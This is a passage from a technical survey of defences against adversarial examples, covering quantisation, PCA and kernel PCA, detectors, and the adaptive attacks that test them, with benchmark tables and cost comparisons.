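The gains against ℓ2 attacks are large. The adversarial training had used ℓ∞ attacks, which spread a small change over every pixel, so the networks remained vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels. Blurring and rounding can remove such isolated changes. On RESISC45, combining the two did far better than using either alone, and blur alone gave 21.47% under the ℓ2 attack. Against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the full method made almost no difference.

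The method depends on adversarial training. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network retrained with blur and per-image codewords had an accuracy of 2.46% under the ℓ∞ attack and 0.75% under the ℓ2 attack.

Feng and colleagues used PGD, replacing the discretisation step with the identity when computing gradients. They also tried several other adaptive attacks, which did no better, and checked the results with Square Attack. In one case Square Attack found slightly more adversarial examples than PGD, cutting the full method's ℓ∞ accuracy on RESISC45 to 50.6%, but with only 500 images the difference could be sampling noise. They evaluated their method more carefully than the designers of most defences in this family did.

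### Vector quantisation of radio signals

Discretisation can also map a group of values to a codeword that is itself a vector. Chen and colleagues note that their argument about separation extends to image patches, and the same boundary problem arises wherever a vector is almost equally close to two codewords.

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, use vector codewords to protect a network that identifies how a radio signal encodes its data. An encoder turns each signal into 64 vectors, and a quantiser replaces each vector with one of 128 learned codewords, usually one close to it. They tested one version in which a decoder rebuilds the signal for a separate classifier, and another that classifies the codewords directly.

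At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, PGD reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy from 100% to about 33%. When Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic passed attacked signals through the quantising autoencoder first, accuracy was above 90%, compared with 54% for a similar autoencoder without codewords. They call these attacks white-box, but they describe no attack on the autoencoder and classifier together. The attacker knew the classifier but ignored the defence. The guided denoiser and MagNet had also looked strong in this setting before they were re-tested.

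The attack on the version that classifies codewords directly was a harder test, because it targeted the defended network itself. This version's accuracy was 99.47% on clean inputs and about 90% under PGD. However, its quantiser chooses codewords partly at random, and Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic do not describe averaging the gradient over several draws or trying a gradient-free attack. Square Attack would be an obvious next test, given its effect on the retrained digit networks.

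## Using the transformation to detect attacks

Most of the defences above try to classify altered inputs correctly. A detector instead computes a score for each input and rejects those that score above a threshold.

The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that the system rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. If attacks are rare, most rejected inputs can be legitimate even when the false-alarm rate is low. For example, if one input in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 95% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects about 51 inputs in every 1,000, and about 50 of them are legitimate.

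Many papers report the AUROC, which summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen legitimate input, so random guessing gives 0.5.

A detector can use a transformation to score an input by its reconstruction error, as in MagNet, or by how few data points lie near it in feature space. The two scores can give different results. Suppose again that all the data lie on the horizontal axis and an attacker moves (1, 0) to (1, −0.11). PCA reconstructs the altered point as (1, 0), so its reconstruction error is 0.11, while every ordinary point has an error of zero. A density score computed after the projection does not detect the attack, because the projection moves the altered point onto an ordinary one.

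### PCA detectors and the border of MNIST

In 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed detecting adversarial images by their unusually large coefficients on the low-variance components. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST, where adversarial and ordinary digits had similar coefficients on the leading components but substantially different ones on the last components. The detector caught attacks by people who did not know about it.

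Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to how MNIST was made. Each digit is centred in a larger frame, so the border pixels are almost always zero. The last components consist mainly of these pixels, and the last 74 together hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. A typical attack turns some border pixels slightly grey, which stands out in those components. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

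Xin Li and Fuxin Li built another early detector, which applied PCA to the values inside a convolutional network. They reported that its first stage caught 80% of adversarial ImageNet images with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner then tested it on MNIST against their own attack, which was not designed to evade the detector, and the first stage caught 62% with 37% false alarms. On CIFAR-10 it caught 56% with 40% false alarms.

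In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) applied PCA to each image separately. They treated the 224 rows of an ImageNet picture as 224 data points, rebuilt the picture from fewer and fewer components, and recorded when the classifier's original label disappeared. A second, small classifier then used the number of components remaining at that point and the label's probability to detect attacks. If the attacker's change lies mostly in the weak components, the wrong label should disappear early.

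Jere and colleagues tested three networks and three attacks, with 100 adversarial images for each of the nine combinations and 128 ordinary images. A detector trained on one combination and tested on the others had an average detection rate of 93.36%. They give no separate false-alarm rate. They also used only ordinary images that the network had classified correctly, which may have made the task easier, since the labels of misclassified ordinary images may be fragile too.

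The attacker in these tests had full access to the classifier but ignored the detector. All three attacks search for the smallest change that flips the label, so removing components can probably change the wrong label easily. An adaptive attacker would search for a change that keeps the wrong label even after components are removed. Carlini and Wagner found something similar with a detector that blurs the image. Blurring undid 80% of the barely successful attacks on MNIST, but when they included the blur in the attack, it needed no larger changes than before.

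### Density in a learned embedding

Feinman and colleagues proposed a density score in 2017. It adds up Gaussian kernel values between an input's features in the network's last hidden layer and those of training images with the same label. An input whose features are far from those of all these images gets a low density and is suspicious.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that the adversarial example had a higher density than the original image 80% of the time, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. The density score worked better on MNIST, where a white-box attack still evaded it but the average ℓ2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing. The attack needed no larger a change when the attacker had only 5% of the training data and built a separate density estimate from it.

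Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, apply a nonlinear map before estimating density. They use t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions and tends to keep neighbours together. For several layers of the network, they learn one map per class and estimate the density of ordinary images on it. A final classifier then detects attacks from how these density scores change across layers. An ordinary digit's score for its own class stays high throughout, while an adversarial digit's score drops to nearly zero.

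The maps had to be trained on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. When Crecchi and colleagues used only ordinary images, the two kinds overlapped on the map. This may be because, as in the example on the horizontal axis, a map learned from ordinary data need not preserve directions in which those data never vary, so it can discard what distinguishes an attack. Crecchi and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. But because the detector needed adversarial examples in training, the results are also consistent with it having learned the traces of a particular kind of attack.

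The detector generalised to some extent to attacks it was not trained on. Crecchi and colleagues trained the maps on examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack and tested the detector on the fast gradient sign method, an iterated version of it, and PGD, all with ℓ2 budgets. The undefended networks had clean accuracies of 98% on MNIST and 77% on CIFAR-10, which fell towards zero under attack. With the detector, average accuracy stayed above 80% on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10, counting a rejected adversarial example as correct. None of these attacks targeted the detector, and Crecchi and colleagues left adaptive attacks for future work.

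### Kernel PCA and unusual images

Kernel PCA has a better record at a related task, out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply it to the features z that a trained network computes just before its last layer. Their score is the reconstruction error in the kernel's feature space:

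$$e(x)^2 = \|\varphi(z)-\bar\varphi\|^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{q} z_j^2,$$

where φ̄ is the average of the training data in that space and the zⱼ are the kept components. The error is the length of whatever the kept components leave out, so the defender never has to solve the pre-image problem.

Whether this works depends on the kernel. Fang and colleagues first scale z to length 1, which is equivalent to using a cosine kernel. Their best version then applies a Gaussian kernel, approximated with random waves, to the scaled features. They trained on ImageNet and tested on four sets of unfamiliar photographs, including Textures (close-ups of surfaces) and Places (scenes). The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

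| Method, with a ResNet-50 network | Average of four sets | Textures | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear PCA | 15.6% | 53.8% | 2.0% |
| Kernel PCA, Gaussian | 5.1% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Kernel PCA, cosine | 41.6% | 91.7% | 17.5% |
| Kernel PCA, cosine then Gaussian | 51.4% | 91.0% | 27.2% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 46.0% | 88.2% | 23.7% |

The plain Gaussian kernel does no better than rejecting 5% of all images at random. In a longer paper with the same main title, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Fang and colleagues explain that the feature vectors of unfamiliar images tend to differ in length from those of familiar ones. This interferes with centring, which has to use the average of the familiar images. Scaling every vector to length 1 reduces the problem.

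Combining the score with ReAct, a method that caps unusually large feature values, raised the share of unfamiliar images caught from 68.6% for ReAct alone to 82.3%. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) included the kernel PCA score in a benchmark and found that scores like this one, based on reconstruction errors and residuals, mostly led on fine-tuned vision transformers, while other kinds did best on convolutional networks.

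But these images, such as a photograph of tree bark, are unfamiliar to the network by accident, and nobody has adjusted their pixels to lower the score. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) reports that two detectors that did well on unmodified unfamiliar images let through a high percentage of the same kind of images after an attacker had optimised them. Both detectors relied on the classifier's confidence, so the result doesn't carry over directly to detectors that use reconstruction error.

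Even attacks that ignore the detector can get past this family of methods. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 out-of-distribution detectors on adversarial examples aimed only at the classifier, and judged all 16 inadequate. They did not test kernel PCA, but they did test two close relatives. Against PGD at 4/255 on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.56. ViM, which combines the classifier's outputs with the part of the features outside the principal components, had an AUROC of 0.05, meaning that it nearly always rated the adversarial image as more ordinary than a real one.

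Conversely, a detector can recognise attacks and miss unfamiliar photographs, so success at one task is poor evidence of success at the other. In the same test, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance (distance from a class average, scaled by how much the features normally vary in each direction) had an AUROC above 0.99. But in the comparison by Fang and colleagues, a detector of that type caught only 12.6% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

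No one appears to have published a test of the kernel PCA score against ordinary adversarial examples, let alone an adaptive attack. An attacker could probably follow the score's gradient, since the scaling, the random waves and the projection are all smooth.

### One known class

Reducing an input to very few components usually destroys information that a classifier needs. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) studies a task where this matters less, because the autoencoder only has to retain enough information to reconstruct a single class. It trains on that class, such as the digit 8, and identifies anything else by its large reconstruction error.

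Lo and colleagues' defence applies linear PCA twice inside the autoencoder. The encoder produces a small grid of positions with many values at each. The first PCA reduces the values at each position to one component, and the second reduces the resulting grid to eight components, so the decoder rebuilds the whole image from eight numbers. The components change as the autoencoder learns, and the defence also uses adversarial training.

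The attacker increases the reconstruction error of images from the known class and decreases the error of all other images. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over ten choices of the known class, for unaltered images and for images attacked with white-box PGD.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Defence | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 25/255 | none | 0.964 | 0.051 |
| MNIST, 25/255 | adversarial training | 0.961 | 0.357 |
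| MNIST, 25/255 | the same with PCA | 0.973 | 0.706 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 16/255 | none | 0.892 | 0.088 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 16/255 | adversarial training | 0.890 | 0.368 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 16/255 | the same with PCA | 0.909 | 0.613 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | none | 0.550 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial training | 0.546 | 0.145 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | the same with PCA | 0.577 | 0.246 |

On digits and clothing, PCA helps a lot under attack and slightly improves the results on unaltered images. Lo and colleagues explain that the decoder rebuilds every input as a member of the known class, so a 3 comes out as an 8 and has a large reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10, the detector is barely better than guessing before any attack. Under attack, it is far worse than guessing, with or without PCA.

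The white-box attacks used gradients computed through the PCA steps, which are differentiable. Lo and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for this defence, one to make the PCA steps change as little as possible and the other to push the compressed features away from those of the original image. Neither did better than plain PGD. This is more adaptive testing than most detectors have received, although an independent attacker might still find a stronger attack.

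The advantage depends on there being only one known class. With two known digits, 0 and 2, the AUROC under attack was 0.412. When Lo and colleagues added the same PCA steps to an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, clean accuracy fell from 83.3% with adversarial training alone to 36.0%, and accuracy under attack fell from 51.2% to 30.6%.

### Why a detector needs its own adaptive tests

To get past a detector, the attacker needs an input x′ within the budget that meets two conditions:

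$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad s(x') \le \tau,$$

where s is the detector's score and τ its threshold. Adding a condition can only rule out adversarial examples, so the smallest successful change stays the same or grows.

In the two-point kernel PCA example, with training inputs at −1 and +1 and σ = 1, the reconstruction error is zero at both inputs, 0.60 at the midpoint and 1.25 at 5. Suppose the classifier's boundary is at 0 and the detector rejects errors above 0.5. An attacker who starts at −1 and stops just past 0 changes the label, but the detector rejects the input. If the attacker continues towards +1, the input becomes more like a typical member of the other class, and its error drops below 0.5 at about 0.37. The detector increases the smallest successful change from 1 to about 1.37 but does not prevent the attack.

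In a real system, finding an input that fools both the classifier and the detector is harder than fooling the classifier alone. The usual method, as in the attack on MagNet, is to minimise a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's score. If the detector's weight is too high, the search ends at an image that the detector accepts but the classifier still labels correctly. If it is too low, the search ends at a mislabelled image that the detector rejects. A researcher who picks a poor weight will see the attack fail and may wrongly attribute the failure to the detector's strength.

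In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) avoided the fixed weight by working at each step on whichever condition the input did not yet meet. They re-tested four published detectors whose original evaluations had reported attack success rates of 13% or less. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the new attacks succeeded 83% to 100% of the time, and at about 8/255 they succeeded every time against all four detectors. The attacks had to produce a specific wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

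One response is to train the detector against this kind of attacker, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) does. The method works like adversarial training, except that the defender adjusts the detector's parameters and the attacker looks for images that fool both the classifier and the detector. The detector then no longer depends on adversarial examples being naturally conspicuous, but every training step has to include an attack, as in adversarial training.

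## Side-by-side comparisons and the costs in accuracy and computation

Most of the figures so far come from separate papers with different models, budgets and attacks. A few studies test several transformations in the same set-up, so their rankings are easier to interpret, provided the attacks were strong enough.

### Sparse PCA against ordinary PCA

An ordinary principal component of MNIST can give weight to all 784 pixels. Sparse PCA limits the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most of them to zero. Steunou and colleagues kept about 5% of the weights, or 39 pixels per component.

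Using fewer pixels per component helps most against ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose a component of length 1 spreads its weight evenly over all 784 pixels, so that each weight is 1/28. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε can change the component by 784ε/28, or 28ε. If the component uses only 39 pixels, the attacker can change it by at most about 6.2ε. Sparsity doesn't help against ℓ2 attacks, because a change of length ε can move either component by up to ε.

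Steunou and colleagues' definitions don't support their claim that sparsity also tightens the general ℓ2 bound. They give every component length 1, so the projection's largest stretch factor is at least 1, and ordinary PCA already achieves that minimum. Sparsity could still increase the certified ℓ2 radius for a particular linear classifier, but it could also reduce it, since sparse components capture less variance and may leave a smaller margin between the classes.

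Both methods were tested on MNIST and on greyscale versions of the aeroplane and frog images from CIFAR-10. Each system kept 100 to 200 components and passed them to a small fully connected network. The white-box attacks were the fast gradient sign method, 40-step projected gradient descent and a 20-step attack with momentum.

On digits, under the single-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy was near chance with ordinary PCA and around 70% with sparse PCA. The gap was wider under the iterative attacks. Steunou and colleagues describe clean accuracy as nearly identical for the two methods.

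The ℓ2 results were closer, as the example above would suggest, but the largest ℓ2 budget was 0.2, far below the 1 or more used in the earlier tests of small digit networks. Sparse PCA also had a slight advantage under Square Attack, the gradient-free search.

The experiment didn't test a network without a projection, so it shows which kind of PCA did better but not whether either is better than no projection. Carlini and Wagner made that comparison for ordinary PCA, and an undefended convolutional network did better. The exact certificates don't cover the tested systems because they require a linear classifier.

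### PCA, wavelets and JPEG on photographs

Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, compared six ways of simplifying a photograph. Two use PCA, with components computed separately for each image. One treats the rows of the image as data points and keeps 36 components, and the other cuts the image into 13-by-13-pixel patches and keeps 13 components. The other four methods are JPEG compression, a filter that removes fine detail, and two methods based on wavelets, which are small localised wave patterns.

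One wavelet method simply keeps a coarser version of the image. The other, soft-thresholding, moves every wavelet coefficient c towards zero by a fixed amount t:

$$\eta(c) = \mathrm{sign}(c)\,\max(|c|-t,\,0).$$

With t = 0.5, a coefficient of 3 becomes 2.5 and one of 0.3 disappears.

Shaham and colleagues placed each method in front of two existing networks without retraining them. These are the accuracies on 1,000 unaltered images from the 2017 NIPS contest:

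| Transformation | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| Soft-thresholding | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Coarser wavelet image | 90.1% | 93.3% |
| JPEG | 88.3% | 91.2% |
| Low-pass filter | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| PCA on rows | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| PCA on patches | 73.0% | 81.1% |

PCA lowered accuracy the most, by between 16 and 23 points on Inception-v3. Part of the loss probably occurs because the network wasn't trained on simplified images. With a retrained classifier, PCA lowered accuracy on digits by less than a point.

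The attackers had three levels of knowledge. The weakest attacker computed adversarial images on Inception-v3 and sent them to Inception-v4. Small changes transferred poorly, so a defence had little to correct. For larger changes, JPEG did best against the two gradient-sign attacks, and soft-thresholding did well against the iterated gradient-sign attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Neither PCA method did well against any attack.

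The second attacker knew the network but not the defence. JPEG was usually at least as good as the alternatives, although soft-thresholding and patch PCA did better under large single-step attacks.

For the third attacker, who knew both, Shaham and colleagues used two single-step attacks. The first filters the gradient so that the attack concentrates on what the defence keeps. For PCA with components U, it computes

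$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(UU^\top \nabla_x L(x)\big).$$

The second attack evaluates the gradient at the defence's output and uses the identity approximation described earlier. JPEG again performed best under both attacks. But the correct gradient for a fixed PCA projection is UUᵀ∇L evaluated at the projected image, and neither attack both projects the gradient and evaluates it there. Both attacks also take only one step, so the white-box accuracies are probably much too high, and a stronger attack could change the ranking.

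*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested cropping, reduced bit depth, JPEG compression, smoothing by total-variation minimisation, and quilting, which rebuilds an image from small patches. The best defences stopped 60% of attacks computed on the target network and 90% of those transferred from another network. The paper argued that their randomness and lack of gradients would make them hard to bypass, but Athalye and colleagues broke them the following year.

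According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Raff and colleagues applied random combinations of many transformations and found that using more of them significantly reduced accuracy on clean inputs. Adding a second transformation doesn't always improve the defence either. In *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (2018), a denoising autoencoder followed by a compressing one defended better than either alone against the fast gradient sign attack. Against a related attack that uses the gradient itself rather than its sign, the pair did slightly worse than the denoiser alone.

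### Singular value decomposition and t-SNE against patches

An adversarial patch replaces only one small region of an image. The attacker can choose any pixel values within that region, so the constraint is on the region's area rather than the perturbation's norm.

*DefensiveDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023) compared a linear and a nonlinear defence against adversarial patches on ImageNet. The linear defence, singular value decomposition (SVD), writes each colour channel as a sum of simple patterns and keeps only the strongest, typically enough to account for 95% of the total. The nonlinear defence is t-SNE. The results are for a ResNet-50 network, whose clean accuracy without a defence was 78.4%. GoogleAp patches can appear anywhere in the picture, while LaVAN patches are always in the upper right corner.

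| Patch | Undefended, with patch | SVD, with patch | t-SNE, with patch | SVD, clean | t-SNE, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleAp, 38 pixels wide | 38.8% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| GoogleAp, 50 pixels wide | 4.5% | 24.5% | 25.8% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| LaVAN, 38 pixels wide | 10.2% | 68.8% | 68.2% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| LaVAN, 50 pixels wide | 2.0% | 24.8% | 25.9% | 74.7% | 73.9% |

The t-SNE figures are hard to interpret. Standard t-SNE repeatedly adjusts the positions of a fixed set of points and gives no formula for placing a new one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues seem to treat the parts of a single image as the points, which would require a new run for every image. The output would then be a few coordinates for each part, but ResNet-50 takes an image as input, and they do not explain how they turn the coordinates back into one. The t-SNE and SVD accuracies on patched images also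 differ by at most three points in all 30 combinations of network, attack and patch size, which is surprisingly close for two such different methods. Without an explanation of how the images were rebuilt, the experiment is poor evidence for nonlinear maps.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues assert that knowing about their SVD defence would not help an attacker, but they describe no attack adapted to it. They also tuned the system on a set of images, half of which contained patches, so some of the gain may come from that tuning.

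### Intrusion detection

Network traffic and programs are harder to alter than images because many of their features are categories or whole numbers, and the altered traffic or program still has to work.

In *Investigating Resistance of Deep Learning-based IDS against Adversaries using min-max Optimization*, AbouKhamis, Shafiq and Matrawy (2019) tested PCA on UNSW-NB15, a collection of normal and malicious network traffic. They trained one set of detectors on 28 selected features and another on 16 principal components. They concluded that PCA reduces evasion, but their tables support a weaker conclusion.

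| Measure | 28 features | 16 components |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, ordinary training, three of the attacks | 99.9–100% | 98.0–99.9% |
| Evasion, ordinary training, one-feature-at-a-time attack | 64.4% | 100% |
| Evasion, adversarial training, all attacks | 15.7–28.6% | 2.9–5.0% |
| Unaltered attacks missed, ordinary training | 18.4% | 5.9% |
| False alarms, all five models | 3.7–6.6% | 7.2–10.4% |

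With ordinary training, PCA gave essentially no protection, and one attack succeeded more often. Results improved only with adversarial training, and PCA may not be the cause, because AbouKhamis and colleagues also changed the network's layers, learning rate, batch size and length of training. The changed network missed a third as many unaltered attacks but raised more false alarms, so it would probably have caught more altered attacks anyway.

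Their text conflicts with these tables in two places. They write that false positives fell, but the rate rose in the tables for all five models. They also give an evasion rate of 2.9% to 3% for a model whose rate in the table is 4.1%. The lower figures belong to a different model.

The attacks may have been weak. All four had almost the same success rate against each adversarially trained PCA model, as one would expect if the attacks changed few of its decisions. AbouKhamis and colleagues also appear to have altered the principal components directly, and they do not check that any working traffic would produce the altered values.

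Abou Khamis and Matrawy, two of the three authors, continued their 2019 work in *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks* (2020). They compared PCA with a method that repeatedly discards the least useful original features. Discarding features gave higher clean accuracy for all three kinds of network, so they dropped PCA before running any attacks.

*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) compared three defences for Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from autoencoders, against a more realistic attack that alters the traffic itself. Removing the 20% of features that attackers could exploit most easily worked much better than adversarial training, and ordinary feature selection helped in some cases. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, changed by no more than 5%.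 The first defence chooses what to remove by how easily an attacker can exploit it, whereas PCA chooses by variance.

### Android malware

*MalPurifier* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) puts a denoising autoencoder in front of an Android malware detector. Each app is represented as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, which record features such as the permissions it requests. The attacker can add an unused permission or put a suspicious call in code that never runs, and the malware still works. Zhou and colleagues trained the autoencoder on malware with increasingly strong adversarial changes and on harmless apps with a little random noise.

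The purifier lowered clean accuracy from 98.72% to 97.00% on the Drebin collection and from 99.23% to 98.57% on the newer Androzoo collection. The false alarm rate on Drebin rose fivefold, from 0.51% to 2.55%, which means about 244 false alarms instead of 49 among the roughly 9,550 harmless apps in the test set.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 17 white-box attacks. On Drebin, the defended system still detected at least 90.91% of the malware, while the best of the seven other detectors fell to 77.37% under its worst attack.

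However, the individual results suggest that many of the attacks failed. Without an attack, the system caught 95.08% of the malware. Eleven of the 17 attacks left that figure unchanged, and four raised it, in one case to 100%. A working attack should never raise the detection rate. The two attacks that lowered it were simple methods that change one feature at a time. A good next test would be a search that adds features one by one, checks the complete system's output after each addition and rejects any that makes detection more likely.

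### Training costs and the kernel matrix

Training the malware purifier took little extra time. On Drebin, the total rose from 592 to 750 seconds, whereas one competing defence based on adversarial training took 21,627 seconds, about six hours.

The memory and computation that kernel PCA needs grow quickly with the number of training inputs, n. The kernel matrix has n² entries. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, that is 3.6 billion numbers, or about 29 GB in double precision. A full decomposition takes on the order of n³ steps, here about 2 × 10¹⁴. An iterative method can find only the leading components in far fewer steps, but each pass still uses the whole matrix.

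Random features avoid the need to build the full kernel matrix. The defender draws D random waves, evaluates each one on every image and runs ordinary PCA on the results. The average product of two images' wave values approximates their kernel value. With D = 2,000, the table of wave values takes 0.96 GB and the calculation needs about nD² steps, roughly 900 times fewer than the n³ needed with the full matrix. N'konzi and Klus measured a peak memory use of 963 MB for this set-up on a laptop, and their runs with the closed-form decoder took 3 to 7 seconds. Runs with the learned regression map took 27 to 35 seconds and used nearly twice the memory.

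Nyström sampling instead picks a subset of the training images as landmarks and compares every image only with those. Using 2,000 landmarks takes about the same storage and number of steps as using 2,000 random features.

The two approximations have different effects on the stability bound. Nyström features are the coordinates of φ(x) after a projection onto the landmarks' part of the feature space. The earlier bound of ε/σ therefore still holds. Random waves offer no such guarantee, because an attacker can choose the direction in which the particular waves drawn are most sensitive. For Gaussian frequencies and inputs with d pixels, the bound grows by a factor of roughly

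$$1+\sqrt{d/D}.$$

The value is 1.63 for digits with 2,000 waves and 1.11 with 60,000. This drop may partly explain why Yadav and colleagues measured more robustness as they added random features.

### The cost of each prediction

The next table gives the approximate computation required per input. The counts are calculated from the model sizes and exclude the classifier, while the two times are the measurements given earlier.

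| Transformation | Example | Work per input |
|---|---|---|
| Linear PCA | digit, 50 components | 39,000 multiplications |
| Exact kernel PCA | digit, 60,000 training images, 100 components | 53 million multiplications |
| Kernel PCA with 2,000 waves or landmarks | digit, 100 components | 1.8 million multiplications |
| Two codewords | digit | 784 comparisons |
| 300 colour codewords | CIFAR-10 picture | 0.9 million multiplications |
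| Denoising autoencoder | Android app, 10,000 features | 13 million multiplications |
| Learned image compressor | ImageNet picture, including classifier | about 20 milliseconds |
| Diffusion purifier | ImageNet picture | over 36 seconds |

A defender can further reduce the computation for colour codewords by storing the nearest codeword for each of the 16.8 million possible colours, so that each pixel needs only one look-up. Kernel PCA takes more computation if the defender uses the iterative pre-image search, because every step compares the current estimate with all the training images again.

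Unlike the other methods, diffusion runs a large network many times for each image, so it takes about 1,800 times as long as the compressor.

### The families compared

The first three rows below use CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and are roughly comparable, although the attacks differ. An asterisk marks a row that cannot be compared directly with any other because its data, budget or task is different.

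| Family | Typical clean-accuracy loss | Strongest attacker faced | What survived | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no transformation | 7.6 points | standard set of white-box and gradient-free attacks | 53% on average, 75% at best | no |
| Diffusion purifiers | not given | white-box, gradients averaged over random runs | about 47% | only with smoothing |
| Codewords with adversarial training | under 1 point beyond adversarial training | white-box, smooth or identity substitute for rounding | 47–53%, at most 1.2 points more than without codewords | no |
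| Codewords on digits* | 0.4 points | gradient-free search | 78% at ℓ∞ 0.3 | yes, for 96% of digits at ℓ∞ 0.1 |
| Linear PCA with a linear classifier* | 0.9 points on digits | exact attack | 80% of correctly classified digits at ℓ2 0.5 | yes, exact |
| Sparse PCA with a small network* | about the same as PCA | white-box, 40 steps | more than with ordinary PCA | only with a linear classifier |
| Kernel PCA* | unknown as a defence | none | unknown | yes, but loose for narrow kernels |
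| Other kernel classifiers* | usually small | white-box and gradient-free | up to 73% at ℓ∞ 40/255 on Japanese characters | possible with a Gaussian kernel |
| Spectral features* | not given | transfer only | unknown against white-box attacks | for the features, not the label |
| "Non-invertible" maps* | not given | transfer only | unknown against white-box attacks | no |
| Autoencoders without adversarial training* | 0.2–4 points | white-box or the attacker's own copies | about 0–1% | no |
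| Denoised smoothing* | depends on the noise level | any attacker within the budget | up to 71% at ℓ2 0.5 on ImageNet | yes, with a small chance of error |
| Detectors of adversarial examples* | 5% false alarms | white-box attack on classifier and detector | nothing at about 8/255 for four detectors | no |
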